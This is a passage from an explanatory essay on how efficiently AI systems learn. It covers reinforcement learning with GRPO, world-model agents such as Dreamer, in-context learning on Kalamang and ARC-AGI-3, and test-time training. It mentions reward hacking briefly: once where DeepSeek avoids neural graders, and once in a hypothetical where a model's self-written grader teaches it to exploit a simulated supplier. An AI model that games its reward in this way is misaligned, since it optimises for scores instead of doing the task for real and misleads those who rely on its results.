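3. The training program compares each rollout with its group. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
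4. The training program adjusts the weights to make every token in an above-average rollout more probable and every token in a below-average one less probable. Larger advantages produce larger adjustments.

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

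GRPO also limits how much each update can change a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 problems, with 16 attempts (rollouts) at each, for a total of 5.3 million rollouts. Over the run, its score on AIME, a contest for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run went through its problems 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 problems and about 26 attempts at each. Patel's estimate of hundreds to thousands of attempts per task is much higher than 26, but students preparing for a contest work through far fewer than 208,000 problems.

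Training needs so many rollouts partly because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model reasons well and then makes an arithmetic slip in the last line, training discourages the good steps too. Good steps turn up more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so these errors in assigning credit average out with enough rollouts. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that a pass/fail reward doesn't show where or why a mistake occurred, and proposes written feedback on each step.

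*DeepSeekMath* also tried using a second model to score each step. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek avoided neural graders on reasoning tasks because of *reward hacking*, in which a model in a long training run tends to find answers that get a high score without being good.

### How much information an attempt provides

The information in a pass/fail result is at most its *entropy*, which depends on the model's chance of success, p:

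H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 50% success rate, each result provides one bit of information. At 1%, about 99 out of 100 results are failures, which provide almost no information because they are expected.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Chance that 16 rollouts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 15% |
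| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 680 | 0.16% |

In supervised learning, which includes pretraining, the training data contains the right answer. A model that gave the right token a probability of p gets −log₂ p bits from seeing it. At p = 0.01%, this is 13.3 bits, about 9,000 times as much as it would get from an average pass/fail attempt with the same success rate. Patel gives the example of completing the phrase "The sky is". A model that sees "blue" can immediately make it more probable. An untrained model learning by trial and error would have to guess from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and almost every guess would be wrong.

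These figures assume that the learner already knows how likely it is to fail, which can exaggerate the difference. If a question has only two possible answers, finding out that one is wrong shows that the other is right, so trial and error provides as much information as seeing the answer. But a long proof can go wrong in thousands of ways, and a failure rules out very few of them.

Patel also argues that improving a success rate tenfold takes roughly the same amount of computation wherever the model starts. Getting from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 therefore takes four such improvements, and trial and error provides little information until the last one, which is a good reason to pretrain first. This helps explain why AlphaZero could learn from self-play alone, since an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50%. It also suggests why presenting easy problems first often helps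 in reinforcement learning, even though it did little for the BabyLM teams.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar comparison per token in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025). He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information during most of pretraining. A pass/fail result provides at most 0.0001 bits per token if the task takes 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 if it takes a million. Overall, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

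Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, at one bit each. DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At Ord's 3 bits per token, that is about 8 million times as much information.

### Why a little information can go a long way

Those 670 kilobytes nevertheless raised the AIME score fivefold. Ord acknowledges that the calculation gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn, and that some information is more useful than the rest. For example, whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, unlike the exact wording of a hasty internet comment, which rarely matters.

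The AI researcher Beren Millidge, who initially agreed with Ord, thinks this difference explains most of the puzzle. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Millidge points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten training steps, which is basically impossible in pretraining. At R1-Zero's settings, ten steps provide at most 5,120 bits. Training a model to copy its own successful rollouts gives it feedback on every token, but works less well. Millidge thinks this is because most of that feedback concerns incidental wording and obscures the part that matters for success.

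A small amount of information can also produce a large improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of eight trained models uses at most three bits of information about the right answers. But the chosen model could be far better than the other seven, and one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful change to a model could be. They kept the 7.6 billion weights of a Qwen model fixed and trained just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, that set the strength of a set of random adjustments to those weights. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the model's score on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement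 learning.

Some of that gain may have come from learning how to present an answer. In a different setup in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on this test, and training 13 numbers raised the score to only 91.8%. The gains on harder tests are more impressive. Across six math tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all the weights.

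26 bytes seem too few to contain much new mathematics, so training probably made the model more consistent at reasoning it could mostly do already. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) supports this interpretation, as it found that practicing on one well-chosen problem could match practicing on thousands. *Mirage or Method* (2025) shows the limits of this approach. Training on one problem brought a Qwen model to 65.2% on a math test, compared with 71.0% for the full training set, but the method barely helped on difficult logic puzzles that didn't suit the model's existing abilities.

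So RLVR can be very sample-efficient if we treat the pretrained model as the learner, but very inefficient for a learner that starts from scratch. Millidge agrees that RLVR can't teach language to a model. Developers increasingly add a *mid-training* stage, in which the model learns from text that resembles the target task, so that some of its attempts succeed when reinforcement learning begins.

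Ord suspects that the shortage of information will mainly limit the range of skills that models learn. Pretraining on the whole internet taught models about fashion and the Ming dynasty even if the developer only cared about programming, whereas RLVR mostly improves the skills it targets. Millidge also expects uneven abilities, because the developer rewards success on only some tasks.

It is less clear how much developers can gain from more RLVR. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, used OpenAI's published charts to estimate that 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as 100 times more computation for answering each question. Ord concluded that further increases in this training would soon become impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) responds that this estimate rests on little data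 and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also noted that RLVR had no well-established public trend like the one for pretraining.

Patel has since become more positive about the small amount of information. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* suggests it may be an advantage, because a narrowly targeted update is less likely to overwrite the model's other skills.

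### Practicing in a learned simulator

A founder whose company fails after two years has learned much more than the one bit of whether it succeeded. She knows which customers complained, which hires worked out and how long the money lasted. Standard RLVR uses events like these only as context for the next action, and the reward comes at the end.

*Model-based reinforcement learning* gets more out of each attempt by training a program to predict what will happen after each action. Every wrong prediction provides feedback, even if the attempt fails. Once the predictions are good enough, the program has a world model in which it can practice.

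*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns this way. It plays for a while and stores what happened. It then trains one network to compress each observation into a short internal description, and another to predict the next description and reward after a given action. Before each move, the program samples several possible actions and simulates what might follow. It repeatedly drops the less promising actions and uses its remaining simulations on the rest. It also trains its *policy*, the part that proposes actions, to imitate the results of this search, so that its proposals improve.

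The program also reuses old experience. An early game shows how a move turned out when the program was still a beginner and played the rest of the game badly, but the same move might turn out differently now. EfficientZero V2 therefore goes back to old positions and simulates how its current policy would continue from them.

The Atari 100k test gives a program 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and the human score is 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 games. The mean was raised by a few games with much higher scores than the human's, such as Demon Attack, where it scored 23,000 points against 2,000.

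It did terribly in some other games. In Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000. In nine games, the human score was higher than that of every deep reinforcement learning program in the comparison. These games mostly require patience, long searches or careful exploration. A program that finds no points in two hours can't use its simulator to locate them. A person who understands that the character is a detective would at least know to look for clues.

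### From Atari to Minecraft

The Dreamer programs, developed by a team led by Danijar Hafner, use imagined experience on a larger scale. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. To get one, a player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground in a randomly generated world. DreamerV3 needed up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at 20 steps per second. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes, although they have already spent many hours learning the game.

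Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it in three phases, using 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. It first learned to predict the next video frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would earn a reward for a given task. Finally, it practiced by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, starting each session from a scene in the recordings and generating what happened next.

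Hafner and colleagues used a hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier OpenAI program that also learned from recordings. Their world model learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video came with a record of the keys and mouse movements. This could matter for robots, because video of people doing things is much easier to find than recordings of a robot's motor commands.

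Dreamer 4's milestone was obtaining a diamond at all, which doesn't show that it plays as well as people. It also had far more examples than a new player gets. But by practicing in imagination, it improved on the strategies in its recordings without making its practice mistakes in the real game.

Small prediction errors can add up in a long simulation. Wang and colleagues suggest that even DreamerV3's imagined sequences of 15 steps may be too long. Dreamer 4 predicts clean images directly at each step, partly to stop errors from accumulating over long videos.

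### Whether imagined practice counts

EfficientZero V2 learns many Atari games about as efficiently as a person, measured by real playing time. But the original EfficientZero simulated dozens of games for every step it took in the real game, according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. At 30 simulations per step, that would be 3 million simulations in two hours of play.

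Byrnes thinks comparisons between AI and people should count repeated passes over the same text, and should count imagined games too. Suppose someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 of its roughly 40 million practice games to learn the rules, and could have simulated the rest internally. Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. A person can't think through millions of chess games in a lifetime, so a program that needs to do so must be learning differently.

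One possible reply is that people also simulate a great deal, mostly unconsciously and much faster than real time, though Byrnes finds this implausible. People may need fewer simulations because they plan in larger steps. Someone planning a trip compares taking the train with driving, without imagining every movement of their legs, whereas programs like EfficientZero mostly simulate one small action at a time.

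However, there is a good reason not to count imagined games as experience. Chollet counts only new information, and a simulator fitted to two hours of Atari contains no information about the game beyond what was in those two hours and what the program already knew. Practice in the simulator helps the program work out what follows from that information, which takes computation rather than more data.

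Byrnes accepts that these methods are useful when real data is limited and computing power is plentiful. If a robot breaks a plate every time it makes a mistake, a million attempts in an accurate simulator cost much less than a hundred real ones.

### Models that build their own practice environments

Language model developers have had less need for learned simulators because they have concentrated on tasks where the real environment is easy to run. Running a program, for example, is usually an easier and more accurate way to find out whether it works than predicting the result. Developers have used simulations mainly to replace what isn't available on demand, especially people. Moonshot used simulated users in training its Kimi K2 model, and Google used simulated consultations in training its medical system AMIE.

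In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel proposes *dreaming*, in which a model builds such environments for itself. After working with someone for a while, the model would write simulated versions of the tasks from that work, practice them many times and update its weights. Current coding assistants can summarize a long session with little computation, whereas dreaming would use a huge amount to turn the session into something like a video game and train on it. Patel sees this as a possible fourth way to turn computing power into ability, after pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Dreaming could also be combined with self-distillation, which trains a model to reproduce what it could do with a whole session in its context.

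Amazon would block a thousand copies of a model practicing the same purchase, so developers build imitation websites and office programs by hand. A model that codes well enough could build these itself, and Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate imitations. Patel considers dreaming beyond software much more speculative, because most of the world is harder to imitate than a website.

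EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 show that practice in a learned simulator can work, but both learned about a single game at a time, and Dreamer 4 had 2,500 hours of recordings. A week of work with one user provides perhaps 40 hours. The model would have to fill the gaps with general knowledge from pretraining and write its own grader, which creates new opportunities for reward hacking. Suppose it has helped a company negotiate with a supplier who once agreed to a discount on the second request. If the simulated supplier always agrees on the second request, a thousand practice negotiations will teach the model to always ask twice, whether or not the real supplier would tolerate it.

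## Learning within a session

A model that still had the original negotiation in its context could account for the supplier's habits without practice. In-context learning needs no training run and can work from a single example, which makes it the most sample-efficient way current models learn.

### How attention stores what a model has read

For each token, every attention layer in a language model calculates three lists of numbers. The *query* describes which earlier tokens would be relevant, the *key* describes the token itself so that later queries can match it, and the *value* holds the information to pass on. The layer compares a new token's query with all the earlier keys, turns the matches into percentages, and uses them as weights to average the earlier values.

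Suppose a user tells a model that a "blick" is a small red wrench and later asks what color the blick is. The query for the later word matches keys from the definition, and the values bring "red" into the calculation of the answer. The model's weights stay the same throughout. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, the software calculates them once and keeps them in a *key-value cache*, which holds everything the model has picked up during the session.

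Looking up a definition is not much of a feat, but models can also work out a new rule from examples. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) proposed that attention does this by imitating a training step. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the question is what 3 maps to. A very simple learner could predict w × input, starting with w = 0. One step of gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, changes w in proportion to the sum of each input times its output. With a step size of 0.2, this gives

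w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

The learner then predicts 2 × 3 = 6. Attention can get the same answer without ever calculating w. If the query is 3, the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are 2 and 4, then

0.2 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 6

The two calculations are the same sum in a different order. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that small transformers trained on problems like this ended up doing nearly the same calculation, though these transformers used a simplified form of attention that skips the percentages. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that the result doesn't carry over to real language models. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answers, whereas a gradient step on a batch of examples doesn't depend on their order. They also found that putting examples in a Llama model's prompt changed its predictions differently than gradient descent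 on the same examples did. So attention can run a small learning algorithm, but a language model may not be doing that when it reads a book.

### Learning a language from one book

In 2023, a team led by Garrett Tanzer tested whether a model could learn to translate a language from reference materials alone. They chose Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that has almost no written text for a model to have trained on but does have a 500-page grammar. They scored translations with chrF, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

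*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best model in the original test scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, while a human linguist with the same materials scored 57.0. The book was too long for the models of the time, so they worked from parts of it. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in the whole book and scored 59.1.

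Whether this counts as matching a person is disputed. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, say both the 2023 and 2024 models fell short of the human. The comparison was also quite weak. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences, and that the human translator in Google's study rated both their own work and the model's.

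Even so, the model learned from very little text. The book contains about 100,000 words, about as many as a child hears in roughly 5 to 18 days. A child couldn't translate anything after 18 days, but the model was already fluent in English and familiar with hundreds of grammars.

Aycock and colleagues then separated the book's example sentences from its explanations to find out which the model was learning from. They used a smaller Gemini model and a version of chrF that also takes word order into account. Translating into Kalamang, the model scored 11.0 with no materials, 34.4 with the whole book, and 33.7 with only the example sentences and their word-by-word glosses. With only the explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the book, it scored 22.6. A human student would presumably learn more from the explanations than the model did.

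They also fine-tuned a small translation model on the same 1,200 or so example sentences. It scored within 0.2 points of Gemini, which was given the whole book. In-context learning is therefore not always more sample-efficient than training, at least when the network being trained can already translate between 200 other languages.

Shaw and colleagues repeated the exercise with Kanuri, a language with almost 10 million speakers in and around Nigeria but few digital resources. Their linguist, who knew little or no Kanuri, translated 102 sentences using a grammar and a dictionary. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given example sentences and a dictionary, scored 19.2 on chrF, compared with 19.3 for the linguist. Both did badly, and native speakers rarely found their translations as natural as a native speaker's. This suggests that models can learn about as much from a reference book as an expert can in the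 short term, and that a reference book is a poor way to learn a language.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same simple rule-learning task. Both tended to work out the rule from the current sequence when the training examples were varied, and to memorize the answers when the same examples kept recurring. People learned better if the varied examples came first, but the transformers did not.

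### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Translation is a language task, which suits a language model. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, built a test out of games that avoid language and outside knowledge as far as possible. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games, which are played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable objects, though they do assume a basic understanding of concepts such as symmetry, gravity and solid objects. Each game has several levels, which get harder by combining what the player has already learned.

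The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level on their first attempt at the game. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, so a model that finished only the first three, matching the human figure on each, would score 6/21, or 29%. If it took twice as many actions, it would score 7%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final score is the average over all games.

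The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored only 48%.

When the test launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Eight months later, the best scores were above 70%:

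| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The standard scores for the November models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier reported 79% for Fable 5.2. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup but lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, its adapted score.

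The setups differ in what the model keeps between moves. OpenAI explains that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

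The adapted setup contains no hints about the games. It lets the model remember its own thoughts, which human players could also do, so the adapted score is probably the fairer comparison with people. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far in attributing Astra's near-perfect result to this supporting software. Software that researchers write for particular games is quite different. In the foundation's early tests, one such program raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

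### Whether this is human-level learning

On the foundation's measure, Astra learns these games from less experience than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. According to Constantin, the foundation revised five metrics after launch, so the exact figures may have changed. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

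The measure doesn't count thinking, so a model can do any amount of calculation between moves. This raises the same question as imagined practice in a simulator. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 a game, compared with about $13 for a human tester. Long deliberation alone doesn't seem to explain the cost, because a run with Astra's reasoning setting at "none" cost even more and still scored 96.7%.

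Some of Astra's efficiency seems to come from describing games compactly. It invented a shorthand for their rules, and when it had access to a programming tool, it wrote small programs to simulate them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built this approach into software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this software, Claude models reached about 99% on the public games, although the team reran low-scoring games with a stronger model. EMPA learned simple Atari-style games in much the same way, but programmers had to write its description language by hand, whereas Astra invented its own.

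The games may also have been less unfamiliar than they seemed. The private games differ from the public ones, but a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle from those tests, a Gemini model correctly referred to color 3 as green, although its prompt had never explained the color codes. If models have now trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, some of what looks like fast learning within a session is prior knowledge of what such games tend to involve.

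Prior knowledge of how things look and move is also useful. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, argue that the original ARC puzzles mostly involve visual ideas such as reflection, symmetry and gravity. They trained an image-processing network with 18 million parameters only on ARC puzzles. After briefly updating its weights on each new puzzle's examples, it solved 54.5% of the test puzzles, and a combination of several such networks solved 60.4%, about the human average. Since such small, narrowly trained networks can do this well, a good score on these puzzles isn't strong evidence of general intelligence.

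*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) makes a similar argument about ARC-AGI-3. People see a picture, but models receive the grid as 4,096 numbers. In a single trial on the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it had only the numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in 6 with a picture, a description of the scene and the ability to run code. The human baseline was about 10. On this view, the low scores in March mostly reflected poor perception of the grid rather than poor learning.

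The foundation disagrees, arguing that perception can't be what limits models because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game in the same number format once it had suitable software. But that software let the model run programs on its history, which may have helped it make sense of the grid. One trial on one level can't settle the question either. Later models did much better while still reading text, so a picture wasn't necessary to overcome the obstacle, whatever it was.

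The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, whereas a new employee may need six months to become useful, working with colleagues who don't follow fixed rules.

### The memory cost of a long session

If a context window could hold those six months, perhaps a model could learn a whole job within one session. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* considers this possibility and argues that the cache would get too big. Its example is Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. For each token, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number:

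80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB

The weights have far less room per token of training text. The model has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens:

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion = 0.075 bits

320 KB is 2.6 million bits, so the model has about 35 million times as much storage for each token in its context as for each token in its training data. This helps explain why a model can quote a contract it has just read but often garbles one it saw in training.

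The software can recalculate the whole cache from the text and the weights, so the cache contains no more new information than the text does. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that models learn 35 million times as much from each token in context. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and picking one of them takes 17 bits. Most of the 2.6 million bits are intermediate results that save the model from processing the text again, but the weights keep only what is useful across many documents. According to Patel, people also compress what they learn, and this helps them generalize.

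A new employee who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour would take in about 2 million words in six months, or 2.7 million tokens. Llama 3's cache for that much text would take up almost 900 gigabytes, more than six times as much as the model's weights. Each employee's assistant would need its own cache, although all the assistants could share one set of weights. With ordinary attention, the computer would also have to read the whole cache for every token it wrote. Video would make both problems much worse, because an hour of it takes about a million tokens.

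These figures are for a 2024 design. Developers now have several ways to shrink the cache or have the model attend to only part of it, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. If that's right, how well models use a long context matters more than whether they have room for it.

### Using a long context well

Petty and colleagues measured this by generating pairs of artificial languages, which couldn't have been in a model's training data. They gave the model a sentence and the complete rules for translating it from one language to the other. Because they had also generated the correct translation, they could check for an exact match instead of relying on chrF, which they found greatly overstated how well models translated.

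GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so models can learn from explicit rules. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of words toward the several thousand needed for something like a human language, and it also dropped for sentences of more than 20 words. The models mostly picked the wrong word from the vocabulary, made up new words or left words untranslated. A person with a dictionary would be slow at this task but would rarely invent a word. GPT-5 is now several generations old, and newer models probably do better, but the pattern suggests that a model may not be able to use the information a job requires even when it all fits in the context.

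The cause might be how models are trained. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Patel that a model may get worse at long contexts if its developer trained it on shorter ones. Patel thinks this suggests that skills learned on short tasks don't fully transfer to long ones. Training on longer tasks should help, but each attempt takes longer and costs more. OpenAI also found that a nearly full context window can slightly hurt performance, which is one reason it prefers to summarize a long history.

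### Notes in place of memory

When a session ends, the operator usually discards the cache. Many AI products therefore have the model write summaries or memory files, which the software puts into the context in later sessions. These notes take little compute, people can read and correct them, and they don't risk damaging the model's other skills.

Comparing the two ARC-AGI-3 setups gives a rough idea of how much information is lost in notes. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra had to rely on notes it chose to keep, and it scored at most 62.7%. When it could keep its reasoning and summarize long histories, it scored 99.9%. It also used 49% fewer tokens in the games it solved both ways. Notes about how to handle a difficult client would presumably leave out more, because these games have simple rules that are easy to write down, and Astra was taking notes for itself about something it had just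 done.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the same conditions, so models may be getting better at taking notes. Another option is to give a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and let it search that record with code. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the ARC Prize's best paper award with such a system. The model doesn't have to decide in advance what will matter, but it still has to know what to look for.

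In the Kalamang results, the model learned more from example sentences than from pages of explanation, so a memory file of past cases might work better than a list of lessons. For example, an assistant that drafts letters for a lawyer could keep 20 of the lawyer's corrected drafts instead of a note to "be more concise". It would have to reread all 20 before every letter, unless its developer found a way to store what it learned from them in its weights.

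## Updating weights while working on a problem

*Test-time training* stores what a model learns in its weights, but normally only while it works on the problem at hand:

1. The software makes training examples out of the input, such as a photo, a puzzle or a long document.
2. It takes some gradient steps on those examples, starting from the model's normal weights.
3. The updated model answers.
4. The software usually restores the original weights before the next problem.

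The first step, finding something to train on, is the hard one because nobody has supplied the right answer. The software can hide part of the input and train the model to fill it in. If the problem comes with worked examples, the software can turn them into practice problems. It can also score the model's own attempts.

The second step doesn't have to change every weight. A common method called *LoRA* freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, or *adapter*. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the adapter might be two smaller tables, one of 4,096 by 128 and one of 128 by 4,096. The software multiplies them together and adds the result to the original table. This leaves about 1 million numbers to train instead of 17 million. Deleting the adapter restores the original model.

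### Adapting to a single photo

The idea dates back at least to the 1970s, when statisticians fitted a separate model to the data points nearest each new case. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave the method its current name and applied it to image recognition, where a network trained on clear photos often fails on noisy or blurred ones.

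They gave the network a second task, telling whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The software did the rotating, so this task needs no human labels. The two tasks shared the network's early layers. When a new photo arrived, the software made altered copies of it, took ten gradient steps on the rotation task and then had the network name the object.

It isn't obvious why practicing rotation should help a network recognize a dog. A small training step of size η on the rotation task changes the recognition loss by approximately

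−η × (g₁ · g₂)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses. Each gradient lists how much a small increase in each shared weight would raise that loss. The dot means multiplying the two entries for each weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the two tasks mostly need the same weight changes, so practicing one improves the other. Across 75 sets of damaged images, this total had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in accuracy.

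On a new test set made to resemble the original, the updates reduced the error rate from 16.7% to 15.9%. On video frames, they raised accuracy for dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy for airplanes at 70.2%. Many of the airplane pictures had black margins that made the rotation obvious, and a plane in the sky can look normal at any angle. The practice task therefore has to be solvable but not trivial.

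Sun and colleagues also tried keeping the update from one photo to the next. This worked much better when all the photos had the same kind of damage. For many kinds, accuracy more than tripled, and it was still rising after almost 50,000 photos. One photo evidently contains only a little of the useful information, and the standard method discards that after each photo.

The method needs no extra labeled data, but it makes each answer much slower. By the paper's formula, ten steps on 32 copies of a photo take 640 times as long as simply classifying it. In preliminary tests, a single larger step worked almost as well as ten.

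### Making a training set from three examples

The original ARC puzzles come with a few pairs of grids that demonstrate a rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Suppose that a puzzle has three pairs, A, B and C, in which colored squares fall to the bottom. The correct output for the new grid is unknown, but the software can pretend that one of the known outputs is missing:

- Show the model A and B, and ask for C's output.
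- Show it A and C, and ask for B's output.
- Show it B and C, and ask for A's output.

Reversing the order of the two examples turns these three practice puzzles into six. Rotating the grids in four ways, with and without a mirror image, gives 48, and randomly swapping colors gives hundreds more. In some of the rotated puzzles the squares fall sideways, but they do so in every grid of that puzzle, so each puzzle still has one consistent rule.

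Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, generated up to 250 practice puzzles in this way for each real one and trained a separate adapter on them. The model then solved several rotated and mirrored versions of the real puzzle, and the software reversed those changes in the answers and chose the most common ones. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from 18.3% to 47.1% on the public test puzzles, though some of that gain came from the voting. Combined with another team's model and program-writing system, the method reached 61.9%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. The combination scored 47.5% on a semi-private set of puzzles.

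Test-time training supplemented in-context learning here. In an experiment, a smaller model solved 38% fewer puzzles when it was trained to turn each input directly into its output, with no other examples in the prompt. It solved 55% fewer when the rotations and other transformations were left out.

Rotations don't work for most problems, so Akyürek and colleagues also tested the method on 27 sets of mostly verbal reasoning tasks, with ten examples each. The average score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. The gains were largest on tasks with a clear pattern, such as closing brackets in the right order. The score fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which requires working through steps.

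The ARC results relied on more than three examples, because the team had already fine-tuned the model on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles. Each test puzzle then took about seven minutes on a data-center chip. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reduced this to 51 seconds on a gaming graphics card, after 98 hours of initial training on a faster chip. Models can also solve these puzzles without updating their weights. The 2024 paper's comparison lists OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, at 82.8%.

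### Memory that trains as it reads

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced attention's growing key-value cache with a small network of fixed size. For each token, the software trains this network to produce the token's value when given its key:

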